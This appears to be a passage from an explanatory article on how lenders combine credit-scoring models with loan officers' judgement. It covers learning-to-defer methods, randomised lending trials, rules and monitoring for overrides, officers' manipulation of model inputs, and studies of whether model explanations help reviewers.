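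In practice nobody knows μ_a(x) in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from results as cases come in. They also raise the penalty for assigning cases to anyone who has had more than their share. In their tests this beat random assignment with the same workloads. The tests differ from the work of a bank's credit department, though. In the one that used bank data, the task was to predict which customers would open a term deposit, and the two "agents" were models that saw different columns of the data. The method also assumed that the right answer is known immediately, whereas a lender may wait a year for it.

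### Learning who will decide a case better

The referral rule needs an estimate of how well the officer will do on this particular case. In learning to defer, a second model supplies it by predicting whether the first model or a person is more likely to get the case right. Older methods look only at the first model's confidence and refer whatever falls below a threshold. Two invented cases show the difference:

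| Case | Model's chance of being right | Officer's chance of being right | Confidence threshold of 75% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New café with a thin file | 60% | 55% | Officer decides | Model decides |
| Haulage firm with irregular income | 85% | 95% | Model decides | Officer decides |

The confidence threshold gets both cases wrong. The model is unsure about the café, but the officer knows even less.

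Early methods of this kind were hard to use in a bank, partly because they needed every reviewer's opinion on every past case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a method called DeCCaF for fraud alerts, where typically only one analyst has looked at each case. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud.
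2. A model of the team estimates the probability that a given analyst will decide a given case correctly. It takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn individual strengths while pooling everyone's records.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within the number that each analyst can handle that day.

Training gives more weight to expensive mistakes. In the central scenario, turning away a genuine customer cost 5.7% as much as letting a fraud through.

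Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. On average, it cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4%. The method probably looks better in this test than it would with real analysts, because the simulated analysts' chance of error came from a fixed formula based on the recorded data, which a model can learn. A real analyst's accuracy also depends on things that no database holds. The team model could learn that an officer does well with bakeries, but it would have no data showing that this bakery's biggest customer was a hospital with new accounting software.

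Some methods train the classifier to specialise in the cases it will decide itself, even if it becomes less accurate on those it will pass to reviewers. Alves and colleagues advise against this because it makes the system less robust when reviewers are away, since the classifier would then be at its worst on the cases it has to take over.

In lending, the second model has to learn how accurate an officer is from an incomplete record of her mistakes. Her bad approvals show up as defaults, but the lender doesn't see which of the applicants she refused would have repaid, so an officer who refuses nearly everyone can look excellent. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants she would refuse and see who repays, though it would have to accept some losses.

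Newer research deals with other awkward facts about review teams:

- **New staff.** *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes an approach that works out a referral policy for an unfamiliar expert from a small sample of decisions.
- **The cost of asking.** *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) selects which experts to consult on each training case instead of paying for all of them.
- **Changing teams.** Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow for experts who come and go and whose accuracy drifts, when the system sees only the answer of the one it asked.
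- **Tiredness.** *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds a reviewer's workload so far to the inputs, so the system can take account of a long day.

Adding experts can also make the system worse. Liu, Cao and colleagues found in *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) that with several experts the classifier itself tends to fit the data poorly, because training also involves learning which expert to trust. Their remedy is to pick one reliable expert for each case, which brings the problem close to the simpler single-expert one.

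All these methods assume that people do better than the model on some cases. Economists have used real loans to study how many such cases lenders have.

### A randomised trial in car lending

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US lender that buys car loans from dealers. The dealer offers a customer's loan to several lenders, which bid for it. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application either to a human underwriter or to an automated system that decided alone. A 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues reports about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

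These were risky loans, with an average interest rate of about 19%. The automated system did better on both main measures:

| Outcome | Human underwriters | Automated system | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a share of the sum invested | 26.4% | 29.1% | 10.2% higher |
| Share of loans that defaulted | about 23.5% | about 21.9% | 6.8% lower |

The system also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest. Its borrowers defaulted less often, even though higher rates normally go with riskier borrowers. Many loans were still running when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. On the roughly 82,000 loans that had already ended, the profit gap was similar, at 2.8 percentage points.

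According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the "machine" was an ordinary regression equation applied to the borrower's risk factors. The human underwriters followed the lender's guidelines, which grouped borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate. Some of the underwriters' worse performance may therefore be due to how coarse these guidelines were.

Jansen and colleagues report that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and that people fell further behind as loans became riskier and more complex. The appendix gives the machine's lead in profit, in percentage points, for nine groups of borrowers:

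| Debt relative to income | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The machine outperformed the underwriters in every group, so "similarly" slightly overstates how well the underwriters did. But its lead was twice as large among borrowers with low scores and high debts as among those with high scores and low debts.

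The researchers measured complexity as the likely error in a default forecast for each kind of loan, which they estimated using loans from before the trial. The machine's profit advantage grew with complexity, even after they controlled for the risk of default.

This is evidence against the practice of sending hard cases to people. A loan counted as complex if a model was likely to predict it badly, and a confidence threshold would refer roughly the same loans. Underwriters did worst on these loans relative to the machine. A loan that is hard for a model to predict, perhaps because the borrower's income is unstable or her debts are complicated, can be even harder for a person.

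The trial compared a machine deciding alone with people working from the lender's guidelines. It didn't test the approach in the referral example, where the officer starts from the model's 11% and adds what she learns on the phone. The results are evidence against giving her the hard cases to decide from scratch, but they don't show whether she could improve on the model's estimate.

### Two objections to the trial

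The underwriters may have misjudged complex loans, or they may have had reasons to approve them anyway. In *Rise of the Machines*, a discussion of the paper, Indarte (2021) points out that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. The lender also demanded a higher interest rate from risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. A higher rate makes a bid less likely to win, so an underwriter who wanted the contract had a reason to keep the loan just under that limit.

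The underwriters' loans did cluster just below 125%, where the machine's lead in profit rose to 7.5 percentage points. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' growing deficit might reflect how they are paid more than how able they are. She suggests checking whether the clustering is stronger among complex loans. The answer affects the remedy, because a lender can fix bad incentives by changing how it pays underwriters but would need to refer fewer loans to them if their ability is limited.

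Indarte also notes that the researchers had data only on loans the lender made, so they couldn't compare all the applicants assigned to each side, and readers have to trust the lender's randomisation.

The other objection is that car loans may be a poor guide to other lending. Borrowers need their cars to get to work, so they have an unusually strong reason to keep paying. Indarte expects that algorithms might do worse where soft information matters more, as with small firms. An article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014) gives some support for this, finding that loan officers were valuable despite their biases, even alongside an automated model that used more than 700 data points on each borrower. The car-loan trial also predates the pandemic, so it provides little evidence of how an automated system performs in a sudden shock.

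### What officers see that a model doesn't

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied the kind of lender that Indarte had in mind. The lender made small, unsecured loans to Chinese businesses, averaging about $8,000, at nearly fixed interest rates. It assigned applications to loan officers at random. Officers could see the recorded data and photographs of the business, and could phone the borrower. Their bonuses depended on the revenue from their loans, so they had less reason than the car underwriters to approve bad ones.

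The officers still made poor use of the recorded data. In Liu's model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, counting each category of an answer as a separate variable. Models fitted to each officer's decisions suggested that the officers relied on only 25 to 56. They also mostly added up the factors one by one and missed cases where one factor changes the meaning of another. For instance, education might matter a great deal in one industry and hardly at all in another. Liu estimates that using the repayment model to give larger loans to the borrowers most likely to repay would have raised profit by at least 38%. The estimate is calculated from past loans rather than a trial, but it suggests that better incentives alone wouldn't close the gap.

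The officers' strength was soft information, which Liu measured as the part of each decision that the recorded data couldn't explain. This measure strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Officers gathered more soft information when a file contained a striking figure, such as a large drop in cash flow, but they also overreacted to such figures and approved loans that were too small. Liu argues that officers make the extra effort because an unusual figure may be a real warning or just noise, and a phone call can settle which, while an ordinary figure gives them less to ask about.

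This suggests that choosing files in which one checkable fact could move the PD across the cut-off would work better than choosing them by the model's confidence. The bakery's file is an example. The cut-off is 6%, and the bakery's PD falls from 8.2% to 3.0% without the three months over its overdraft limit. Software can find these files by recalculating the PD with each doubtful input set to a normal value. The officer then has a specific question to investigate, and the model still weighs everything else.

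Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who work with a model instead of competing with it. At another Chinese lender to small firms, a model makes a recommendation on every application and an officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's recommendations would have earned. On average, the officers lowered profit by about 0.5% of the sum lent, but they raised it in 52% of cases, and the middle half of the results spanned more than six percentage points. Interviewing everyone achieved little on average because large gains and large losses cancelled out. A good referral rule could help most when results vary this much.

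The officers added more when their notes recorded soft information, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether the family would support the borrower. This fits a trade-credit experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, in which discretion helped most with clients who had little public presence. The officers added less when the borrower also had loans from other lenders, or was in an industry where the officer had little experience. These are correlations, so they don't prove that matching borrowers to officers who know their industry would raise profit, but a lender could test that cheaply by assigning some files at random.

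Officers also did slightly worse at the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. If a lender refers too many cases, officers may therefore do worse on the ones where their review is useful.

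## Setting rules for overruling the model

When a file is referred to a loan officer, the lender must also decide what she may do if she disagrees with the model, what she must record and who can stop her. Loose rules let her correct the model's mistakes but also add her own, while strict rules can lead her to use her judgement where others can't see it, which makes decisions harder to check without making them more accurate.

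### Overriding the output and changing the inputs

An officer can overrule the model by approving a loan it would decline or declining one it would approve. On the bakery's loan, a wrong approval costs the bank £47,000 and a wrong refusal costs it £3,000 in lost profit, which is a reason to guard approvals more closely. But while wrong approvals show up as defaults, the bank doesn't see whether a firm it refused would have repaid, so an officer can turn away sound firms for years without anyone noticing.

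She can also reach the same decision in two ways. Suppose she wants to lend to the bakery because she knows the hospital caused its three months over the overdraft limit. She can leave the PD at 8.2% and record that she approved the loan against the model, which is an override. Or she can change the months over the limit from three to zero, and the model then produces a PD of 3.0% and the loan passes like any other.

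The altered input causes problems later. The bank will price the loan for a 3.0% risk based on her judgement. A validator comparing PDs with defaults will count the bakery among the safe firms. If the bank refits the model on its records, it will train the model on a false overdraft history.

An officer should change an input when the recorded fact is false, for instance because the bank has confused the bakery with another firm of the same name. If the fact is true but misleading, she should override the output. The bakery did spend three months over its limit, so its case calls for an override. This rule is hard to enforce because a tiny change to an input can change the decision. Entering two months instead of three brings the bakery's PD to just under the 6% cut-off.

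### What happened at a bank that banned overrides

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered each applicant's income, costs, assets and liabilities. Software combined these with other data, such as an external credit score, into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and refused any application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a refusal, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating as often as they liked.

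She had good reason to. Bonuses could reach 25% of salary and depended on the volume and terms of an officer's loans, but not on whether borrowers defaulted. One officer made five attempts at a €4,000 loan in 13 minutes, when the cut-off was 11:

| Attempt | Liabilities entered | Monthly income entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Refused by the software |
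| 2 | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Refused by the software |
| 3 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Rejected by the officer |
| 4 | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Refused by the software |
| 5 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Accepted |

A rule change showed that this happened in more than one file. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications first rated 12 had passed before and now failed, and the average number of attempts on them rose from 1.9 to 2.8. For applications first rated 10, which passed under either rule, the average stayed at 1.8. Over the whole period, about 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt passed by the last.

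Some of these changes were presumably honest corrections, but the default rates suggest that many were not. Before 2009, among loans that only just passed with a rating of 14, 7.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts, compared with 12.2% if she had made more. After the change, the figures at the new cut-off of 11 were 7.8% and 10.1%. The gap was statistically significant only at the cut-off. Defaults were also more common when attempts followed each other quickly, and when officers had lowered the costs or liabilities recorded for an applicant. Officers would have needed documents to add income or assets, but they could simply leave out a debt.

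Berg, Puri and Rocholl estimate in the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), that the incentives behind this manipulation cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. The researchers conclude that a bank must either remove the skewed incentives or be able to reliably detect false inputs.

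The bank already had the data to detect them. Its official records kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored every attempt, and the risk staff rarely looked at it. A bank in this position could review every file that crossed the cut-off after several attempts. It could also withhold the rating until the officer has submitted her inputs, and make her explain any later correction.

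The study shows that banning overrides left officers at this bank with plenty of discretion, in a form that the bank's official records didn't capture. It doesn't show that allowing overrides would have made them more honest. These officers also had strong reasons to inflate their figures, so the study doesn't show that officers on a fixed salary would do the same.

### Limits, reasons and evidence

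If a bank allows overrides, it can limit their size, for example by letting an officer lower a PD by at most a third. She could then bring the bakery from 8.2% to 5.5%, below the cut-off, but she couldn't approve any firm with a PD above 9%. If the model's PDs are right and she chooses no worse than at random, the bank would lose at most about £1,500 per loan on average, the expected loss at 9%. The limit does most harm when the model has missed something large. A firm with a PD of 15% may have just signed a ten-year supply contract, but the officer could only pass the file to someone with more authority.

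Many lenders also ask the officer to pick a reason code from a short list, such as "one-off event" or "new contract". The bank can then count the reasons and notice when one keeps recurring. Picking a code takes little time, but an officer in a hurry can pick any code the system accepts, and may be tempted to use "other" if it is on the list. So a bank that wants to learn from the codes has to read a sample of the files behind them.

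If managers often overrule the model for the same reason, that reason may belong in the model. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank, where managers could change the rating that a scorecard had produced. Machine-learning models using the bank's files, which included assessments of each borrower's management, reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. If managers are that predictable, many of their adjustments follow patterns that the bank could add to the scorecard, where a validator could test them. The study didn't examine whether the loans defaulted, so the managers' adjustments may not be worth copying.

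Requiring evidence goes further than requiring a reason. The bakery's officer would have to attach the hospital's letter, which protects the bank against borrowers with plausible stories and officers who want to believe them. But collecting evidence takes her time, and the bank can't use anything she knows but can't document. The rule also favours borrowers whose customers will confirm things in writing. The European bank's officers did damage by changing items that needed no documents, which suggests that if a bank asks for proof only when an officer adds income, she can still omit a debt.

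The bank could ask for more proof when an officer overrules the model to approve a loan than when she overrules it to refuse one. A rumour that a firm has lost its biggest customer is poor evidence, but it may justify delaying a loan for a week while the officer checks. A rumour that the firm has won a major customer should not be enough to approve the loan.

### A second approver

A second approver can catch a colleague's mistake and makes it harder for one person to push through a bad loan. But two people then spend time on the file, and the loan officer may change what she reports because she expects someone to correct it.

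Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that small-business loan officers proposed inflated ratings for their clients when someone else had to approve their assessments. The approvers expected this and partly reversed the inflation. More experienced officers were selective about which parts of the rating they inflated.

Suppose ratings run from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest, and an officer thinks a firm deserves a 6. She expects the approver to take off a point, so she proposes a 7 and gets the 6 she wanted. A new colleague who honestly proposes a 6 for a similar firm gets a 5. The two firms have different ratings because one officer understands the approver better. A validator who sees only the final ratings can't detect this, so the bank should also keep the proposed ratings and compare both with what happened to the loans.

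Clear responsibility for the rating may help. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) found that one bank's internal ratings then predicted loan outcomes better. Ratings were also more informative when the officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together for longer. This is an argument against rotating approvers too often, though approvers may also find it harder to refuse a colleague they have known for years.

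Some banks separate selling from rating instead. At the US bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, one person looked for borrowers and another set the rating. The bank judged the salesperson on the number of deals and the rater on the amount of risk taken. The rater then has no commission to protect, but may know the borrower less well.

### Allowing only more cautious changes

Under a one-way rule, an officer may raise a PD or decline a loan but may not do the reverse. This prevents officers from using overrides to approve bad loans to meet a sales target, but it also prevents the bakery's officer from using what she knows. If the bank has already set its cut-off at its break-even point, one-way changes can only reduce lending, and the bank will never see most of the resulting mistakes.

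A bank may get much of the same caution from how it assigns and rewards the work. The managers in Harding and Vasconcelos's study could move ratings in either direction, and most of their changes were towards higher risk. Since the bank judged them on the risk they took, these changes may reflect their incentives as much as the borrowers' risk. An officer rewarded for lending would probably move ratings towards lower risk.

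The main argument against a one-way rule is that when officers know something the model doesn't, it may more often be good news than bad. An experiment with suppliers that sell on credit offers some evidence for this.

### A trial of giving lenders more discretion

A supplier that lets a customer pay later is making a short loan, usually without interest. Many suppliers buy scores from Credit2B, a US company whose neural network estimates whether a customer will pay on time. The network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should let the customer owe. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a trial, run with Credit2B, that involved 428 such lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers.

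Before the trial, some lenders had to follow the recommended credit line strictly, while others could make small changes themselves or larger ones with a senior manager's approval. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received an on-screen slider, initially set at the model's recommendation. They could move it to adjust the score and credit line, with instructions to use their expertise and private information. Their changes carried through to the credit report that many lenders had to file to get a loan approved, so the slider in effect relaxed their employers' controls. The lenders didn't know they were in an experiment.

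Costello and colleagues report that deviation from the model increased 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. That means about 18 percentage points, on top of an average gap of about 51% between what lenders lent and what the model recommended. Lenders with the slider didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which suggests that lenders had more to add about customers the model underrated. A tight size limit would have blocked the large increases, and so would a rule that allowed only cuts.

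The researchers then followed the borrowers for two months. The table shows how outcomes changed for lenders with the slider, relative to those without it. The credit scores come from the agency Experian, whose model doesn't use Credit2B's lending data.

| Borrowers | Late payment | Experian score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13% larger fall | +2.8 points |
| Private firms without social media accounts | 18% larger fall | +3.9 points |
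| Private firms with social media accounts | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Firms with publicly traded shares | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Firms that borrow from many lenders | Worse, but weak evidence | No clear difference |

Discretion thus helped mainly with very opaque firms, meaning private ones with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. For private firms with an account, the model alone did about as well.

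Results got worse where lenders competed for a customer. Besides the weak evidence on late payment, slightly more loans went to debt collectors, and Credit2B's own score fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win business, since orders rose 68% more among lenders with the slider. This is plausible, but the order data cover each lender as a whole, so they can't show that the extra orders came from the contested customers. The 68% estimate is also so imprecise that the true effect could be only a few per cent.

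Credit2B's network predicted late payment, but if the explanation is right, the lender also cared about sales. An override that looks like a mistake to a risk manager may be a deliberate commercial choice, so officers should have a reason code for recording that.

Andrew Sutherland, an accounting scholar at MIT, doubts in *Technology is changing lending* (2020) that the lenders were mainly using soft information. He points out that the extra deviations were concentrated among newer clients, whom lenders had had little time to get to know. They also appeared larger for public firms than for private ones, although public firms publish accounts. He considers explanations based on peculiarities of trade credit and on salience, the tendency to act on whatever stands out. If salience was the cause, the slider might have led lenders to reconsider credit lines they would otherwise have left alone.

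Costello and colleagues reply that lenders reported investigating new clients most thoroughly, at a stage when the model also has few past transactions to learn from. The difference between public and private firms is weak evidence either way, because the comparison had only 1,661 observations of public firms and the gap could be due to chance. The salience explanation is harder to dismiss. If it is right, a bank might get part of the benefit simply by asking officers to reconsider certain files.

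The trial has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge:

- Two months is too short to show how the extra discretion affects losses over a full credit cycle.
- They didn't register their analysis in advance, so they could have chosen the subgroups after seeing the results. A separate method that searches for subgroups automatically pointed to similar borrowers.
- Trade credit carries no interest and is tied to a sale, so the results may not apply to bank loans.
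- Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

The published paper, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports the same overall pattern, with stronger effects for borrowers without social media accounts and in competitive markets.

The scoring model dates from 2017, well before current AI systems. A newer system might gather more information about a small firm without a social media account, which would shrink the group where discretion helped. It still couldn't use what a customer told the lender on the phone unless somebody wrote it down.

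Credit2B's system also failed to save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. Lenders sometimes recorded comments about their customers, but only 18% of the loans with larger deviations had a comment from the past year, compared with 6% of the others. A validator at one of these firms would have found credit reports with altered lines and usually no explanation. Saving the model's original figure beside the adjusted one would have taken almost no effort.

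### When the override rate rises

Rules for single cases can't show that officers as a group are gradually disagreeing with the model more often. To detect this, a bank can set a trigger, for example by investigating whenever officers approve more than 8% of the applications that the model would decline. But officers who know about the trigger may hold back a justified override when the rate is near 8%, or change an input to the model instead. At the European bank the override rate was zero throughout, so a bank should also count the files that officers rescore.

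Suppose a lender's model declines 1,000 applications a month. Officers approve 38 of them anyway in March and 110 in September. This rise in the override rate, from 3.8% to 11%, could have at least three causes.

In June, a data supplier changed its file format, and the model began wrongly treating missing tax records as unpaid tax. Officers phoned the firms, found that the tax had been paid and approved the loans.

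In March, 100 of the declined applicants had PDs between 6% and 9%, and officers approved one in five of them. The other 900 had higher PDs, and officers approved one in fifty. By September, a rival had stopped lending to small firms and its customers were applying here instead, so 500 of the declined applicants fell in the lower band and 500 in the higher. Officers applied the same standards but approved 110 applicants, up from 38 in March.

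In July, the lender raised its officers' sales targets and tied their bonuses to volume. Officers who are behind on their targets look for loans among the applications just beyond the cut-off.

Experimental evidence suggests that the last effect can be large. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) found that when a bank switched some of its small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on volume, those officers made 31% more loans. Loan sizes rose by 15% and the likelihood of default by 28%.

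The total override rate can't tell the three causes apart, but other data usually can:

| What to check | Failing model | Changed market | Sales target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate among applicants with similar PDs | Rises | Stays the same | Rises, mostly near the cut-off |
| Who overrides more | Most officers | Most officers | Mainly officers behind on their targets |
| When the rise occurs | After a change to the data or model | As the mix of applicants changes | Before bonus deadlines |
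| Reasons recorded | One specific reason recurs | Much as before | More vague reasons |
| Defaults on the overridden loans | Fewer than the model predicted | Much as before, relative to the PDs | As many as predicted, or more |

The comparison by probability of default (PD) is the quickest check, because the lender already has the data. It isn't conclusive, since a change in the market can also make the model wrong. For example, the newcomers might be safer or riskier than their PDs suggest because the rival had already screened them.

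Defaults are the most direct evidence of whether the officers were right, but they arrive late and in small numbers. If the model is exactly right and the lender follows 40 overridden loans with PDs of 8%, it should expect about three defaults, but there is roughly a one in ten chance of six or more. While it waits, the lender can give a random sample of overridden files to an officer who has no sales target and doesn't know what her colleague decided.

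The lender should find the cause of a higher override rate before tightening the rules. A size limit might help if officers are chasing a target, but if the data feed has broken, the limit would stop them from correcting the model's mistakes.

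## Helping the reviewer notice when the model is wrong

Override rules only work if the officer overrules the model on the right files, meaning that she disagrees when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. Her override rate doesn't show whether she does this. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 applications. The model makes the wrong decision on 100 of them, and each officer overrules it 80 times:

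| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions she corrected | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right decisions she reversed | 20 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 60 | 140 |

Officer A cuts the number of wrong decisions by 40, and officer B raises it by 40. An officer who picked her 80 overrides at random would correct about eight of the model's errors and end up with about 164 wrong decisions.

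If both kinds of mistake cost the same, an officer helps only when more than half of her overrides correct an error. But the bakery's bank breaks even at a PD of 6%, so when she approves firms that the model refused, 94% of them must repay just to cover the losses on the rest. A better model also leaves fewer errors to find, which makes it easier for a well-meaning officer to do harm.

### What an explanation shows the reviewer

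Lenders often try to help by showing the officer why the model reached its result. They usually use feature attribution, which splits a prediction into a contribution from each input. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, calculates how far each input moves the borrower's prediction from the model's average output.

In logistic regression with independent inputs, each contribution to the score is the input's weight times the gap between the borrower's value and the average. Suppose the bank's average borrower has a cash-flow ratio of 1.8 and one month over the limit, and a quarter of borrowers are less than three years old:

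| Input | Bakery | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | – | – | – | −4.16 |
| Cash flow divided by debt payments | 1.3 | 1.8 | −1.20 | +0.60 |
| Months over the overdraft limit | 3 | 1 | 0.35 | +0.70 |
| Firm less than three years old | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.45 |

The four contributions add up to the bakery's score of −2.41. For a boosted model, the software has to test combinations of inputs to find each contribution. It combines some of the bakery's values with values from other firms, measures how the prediction changes when it adds one more of the bakery's, and averages these changes over the different orders in which it could add them. LIME, another common method, varies the inputs many times and fits a simple formula to the model's predictions near this case.

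The table shows the officer that the three months over the limit raised the score most, so she should check them first. If the bank had confused the bakery with another firm, she might notice at once. But the table describes only the model's calculation, and the model has no input for a hospital that pays late, so the table can't show that the three months are misleading. The breakdown is just as neat when the recommendation is wrong, which may make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

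Researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, ran an early test with working fraud analysts (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021). The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them less accurate, and explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), brought the test closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

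### When disagreement improves loan decisions

More recent experiments with loan evaluators suggest that explanations can help under some conditions. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026), people and a model assessed loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about each applicant, with or without the model's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the model alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

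In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the model was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. In a hypothetical case, an officer starts with the files where her evidence is strongest, and her first 40 overrides correct 32 errors and create 8. The next 40 correct 20 and create 20, for no net gain. By then she is looking for reasons to disagree, and another 40 correct 8 errors and create 32, cancelling the gain from the first 40.

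Wang, Zhang and Lu also examined what made disagreement useful. When evaluators and the model weighed factors in the applications differently, they disagreed more often, but the decisions didn't improve. This makes sense because an officer who gives more weight to a firm's age than the model does will often disagree with it, but not especially on the applications where the model is wrong.

Reviewers judged better when to disagree with the model if its rationale contradicted itself. For instance, a rationale might count a shop's rising card payments in its favour and its rising bank deposits against it, although both reflect the same growth in sales. An officer can notice this contradiction without understanding the model, and she can check the bank statements.

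According to Lu, showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals. A bank that judged the explanations by the change in override rate would have missed this benefit.

### Long files and explanations together

Lu and Zhang varied the amount of information given to evaluators in an experiment with a large Asian microloan company (*1 + 1 > 2?*, 2025). Some evaluators saw 12 items about an applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited places such as shopping malls and hospitals.

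W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, an article from the university where Lu works, gives these default rates for the long file:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.6% |
| Model alone | 5.2% |
| People with the model's recommendation and explanation | 3.1% |

Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the model's own decisions only when they had both a long file and explanations. They then reconsidered the case and connected facts the explanation had highlighted with others they had overlooked, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

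In one example, the model treated spending on online games as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they were more likely to play. Evaluators who saw the explanation tended to reconsider, and the gap between men and women shrank.

A default rate doesn't show how many good applicants the lender refused, so a fall from 5.2% to 3.1% needn't mean higher profits. Lu's account of fewer wrongful refusals in *The Power of Disagreement* is somewhat reassuring. But the two studies share two researchers and have very similar designs, so they confirm each other less strongly than studies by unrelated teams would. The long file would also be hard for other lenders to copy, because many couldn't lawfully collect data on an applicant's alcohol purchases and movements, and others wouldn't want to.

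### When professionals barely use the model

A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had less encouraging results. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) tested 1,411 banking and hiring professionals in Germany and Italy.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In a game that imitated a loan, each applicant received 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back. The bankers later looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had sent back. The hiring professionals did the same, but tried to pick people who had solved many sums in five minutes.

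About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others received recommendations from either a "generic" model, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which left both out. The researchers told them which model they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each recommendation came with an explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers used LIME to work out how each characteristic affected the result, and that participants saw a plus or minus grade beside each one.

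Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. But they followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, and choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the recommendation 50% of the time. The equal rates therefore mostly show that people made little use of either model.

The average results for the two professions were:

| | Lending: units repaid per 100 lent | Hiring: sums solved |
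|---|---|---|
| No model | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| With the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| With the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| If participants had always followed the fair model | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| If participants had always followed the generic model | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The bankers without a model did about as well as random choice, and those with a model did no better. Always following the model would have improved their results, but probably by less than the table shows, because the researchers fitted the models to the same pool of applicants that the professionals chose from. Models usually do worse on new people.

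Hiring professionals reported relying on the model more than bankers did, and they rated it as fairer and more accurate. These ratings didn't depend on which model people had in either profession. People who said they relied on the model didn't follow it more often, so a bank shouldn't expect to detect automation bias or algorithm aversion by asking its officers how much they rely on the model.

Without a model, the bankers didn't discriminate by gender or nationality, so the preference for women in the combined results came mainly from hiring. The main estimates of how the models changed discrimination also combine the two professions, and show that the generic model moved choices towards men and away from Italians. The report's summary describes a bias against women, but its detailed analysis describes a weaker preference for them, so it is unclear whether women ended up at a disadvantage.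 The fair model reduced the gender imbalance but did not change German participants' bias against Italians.

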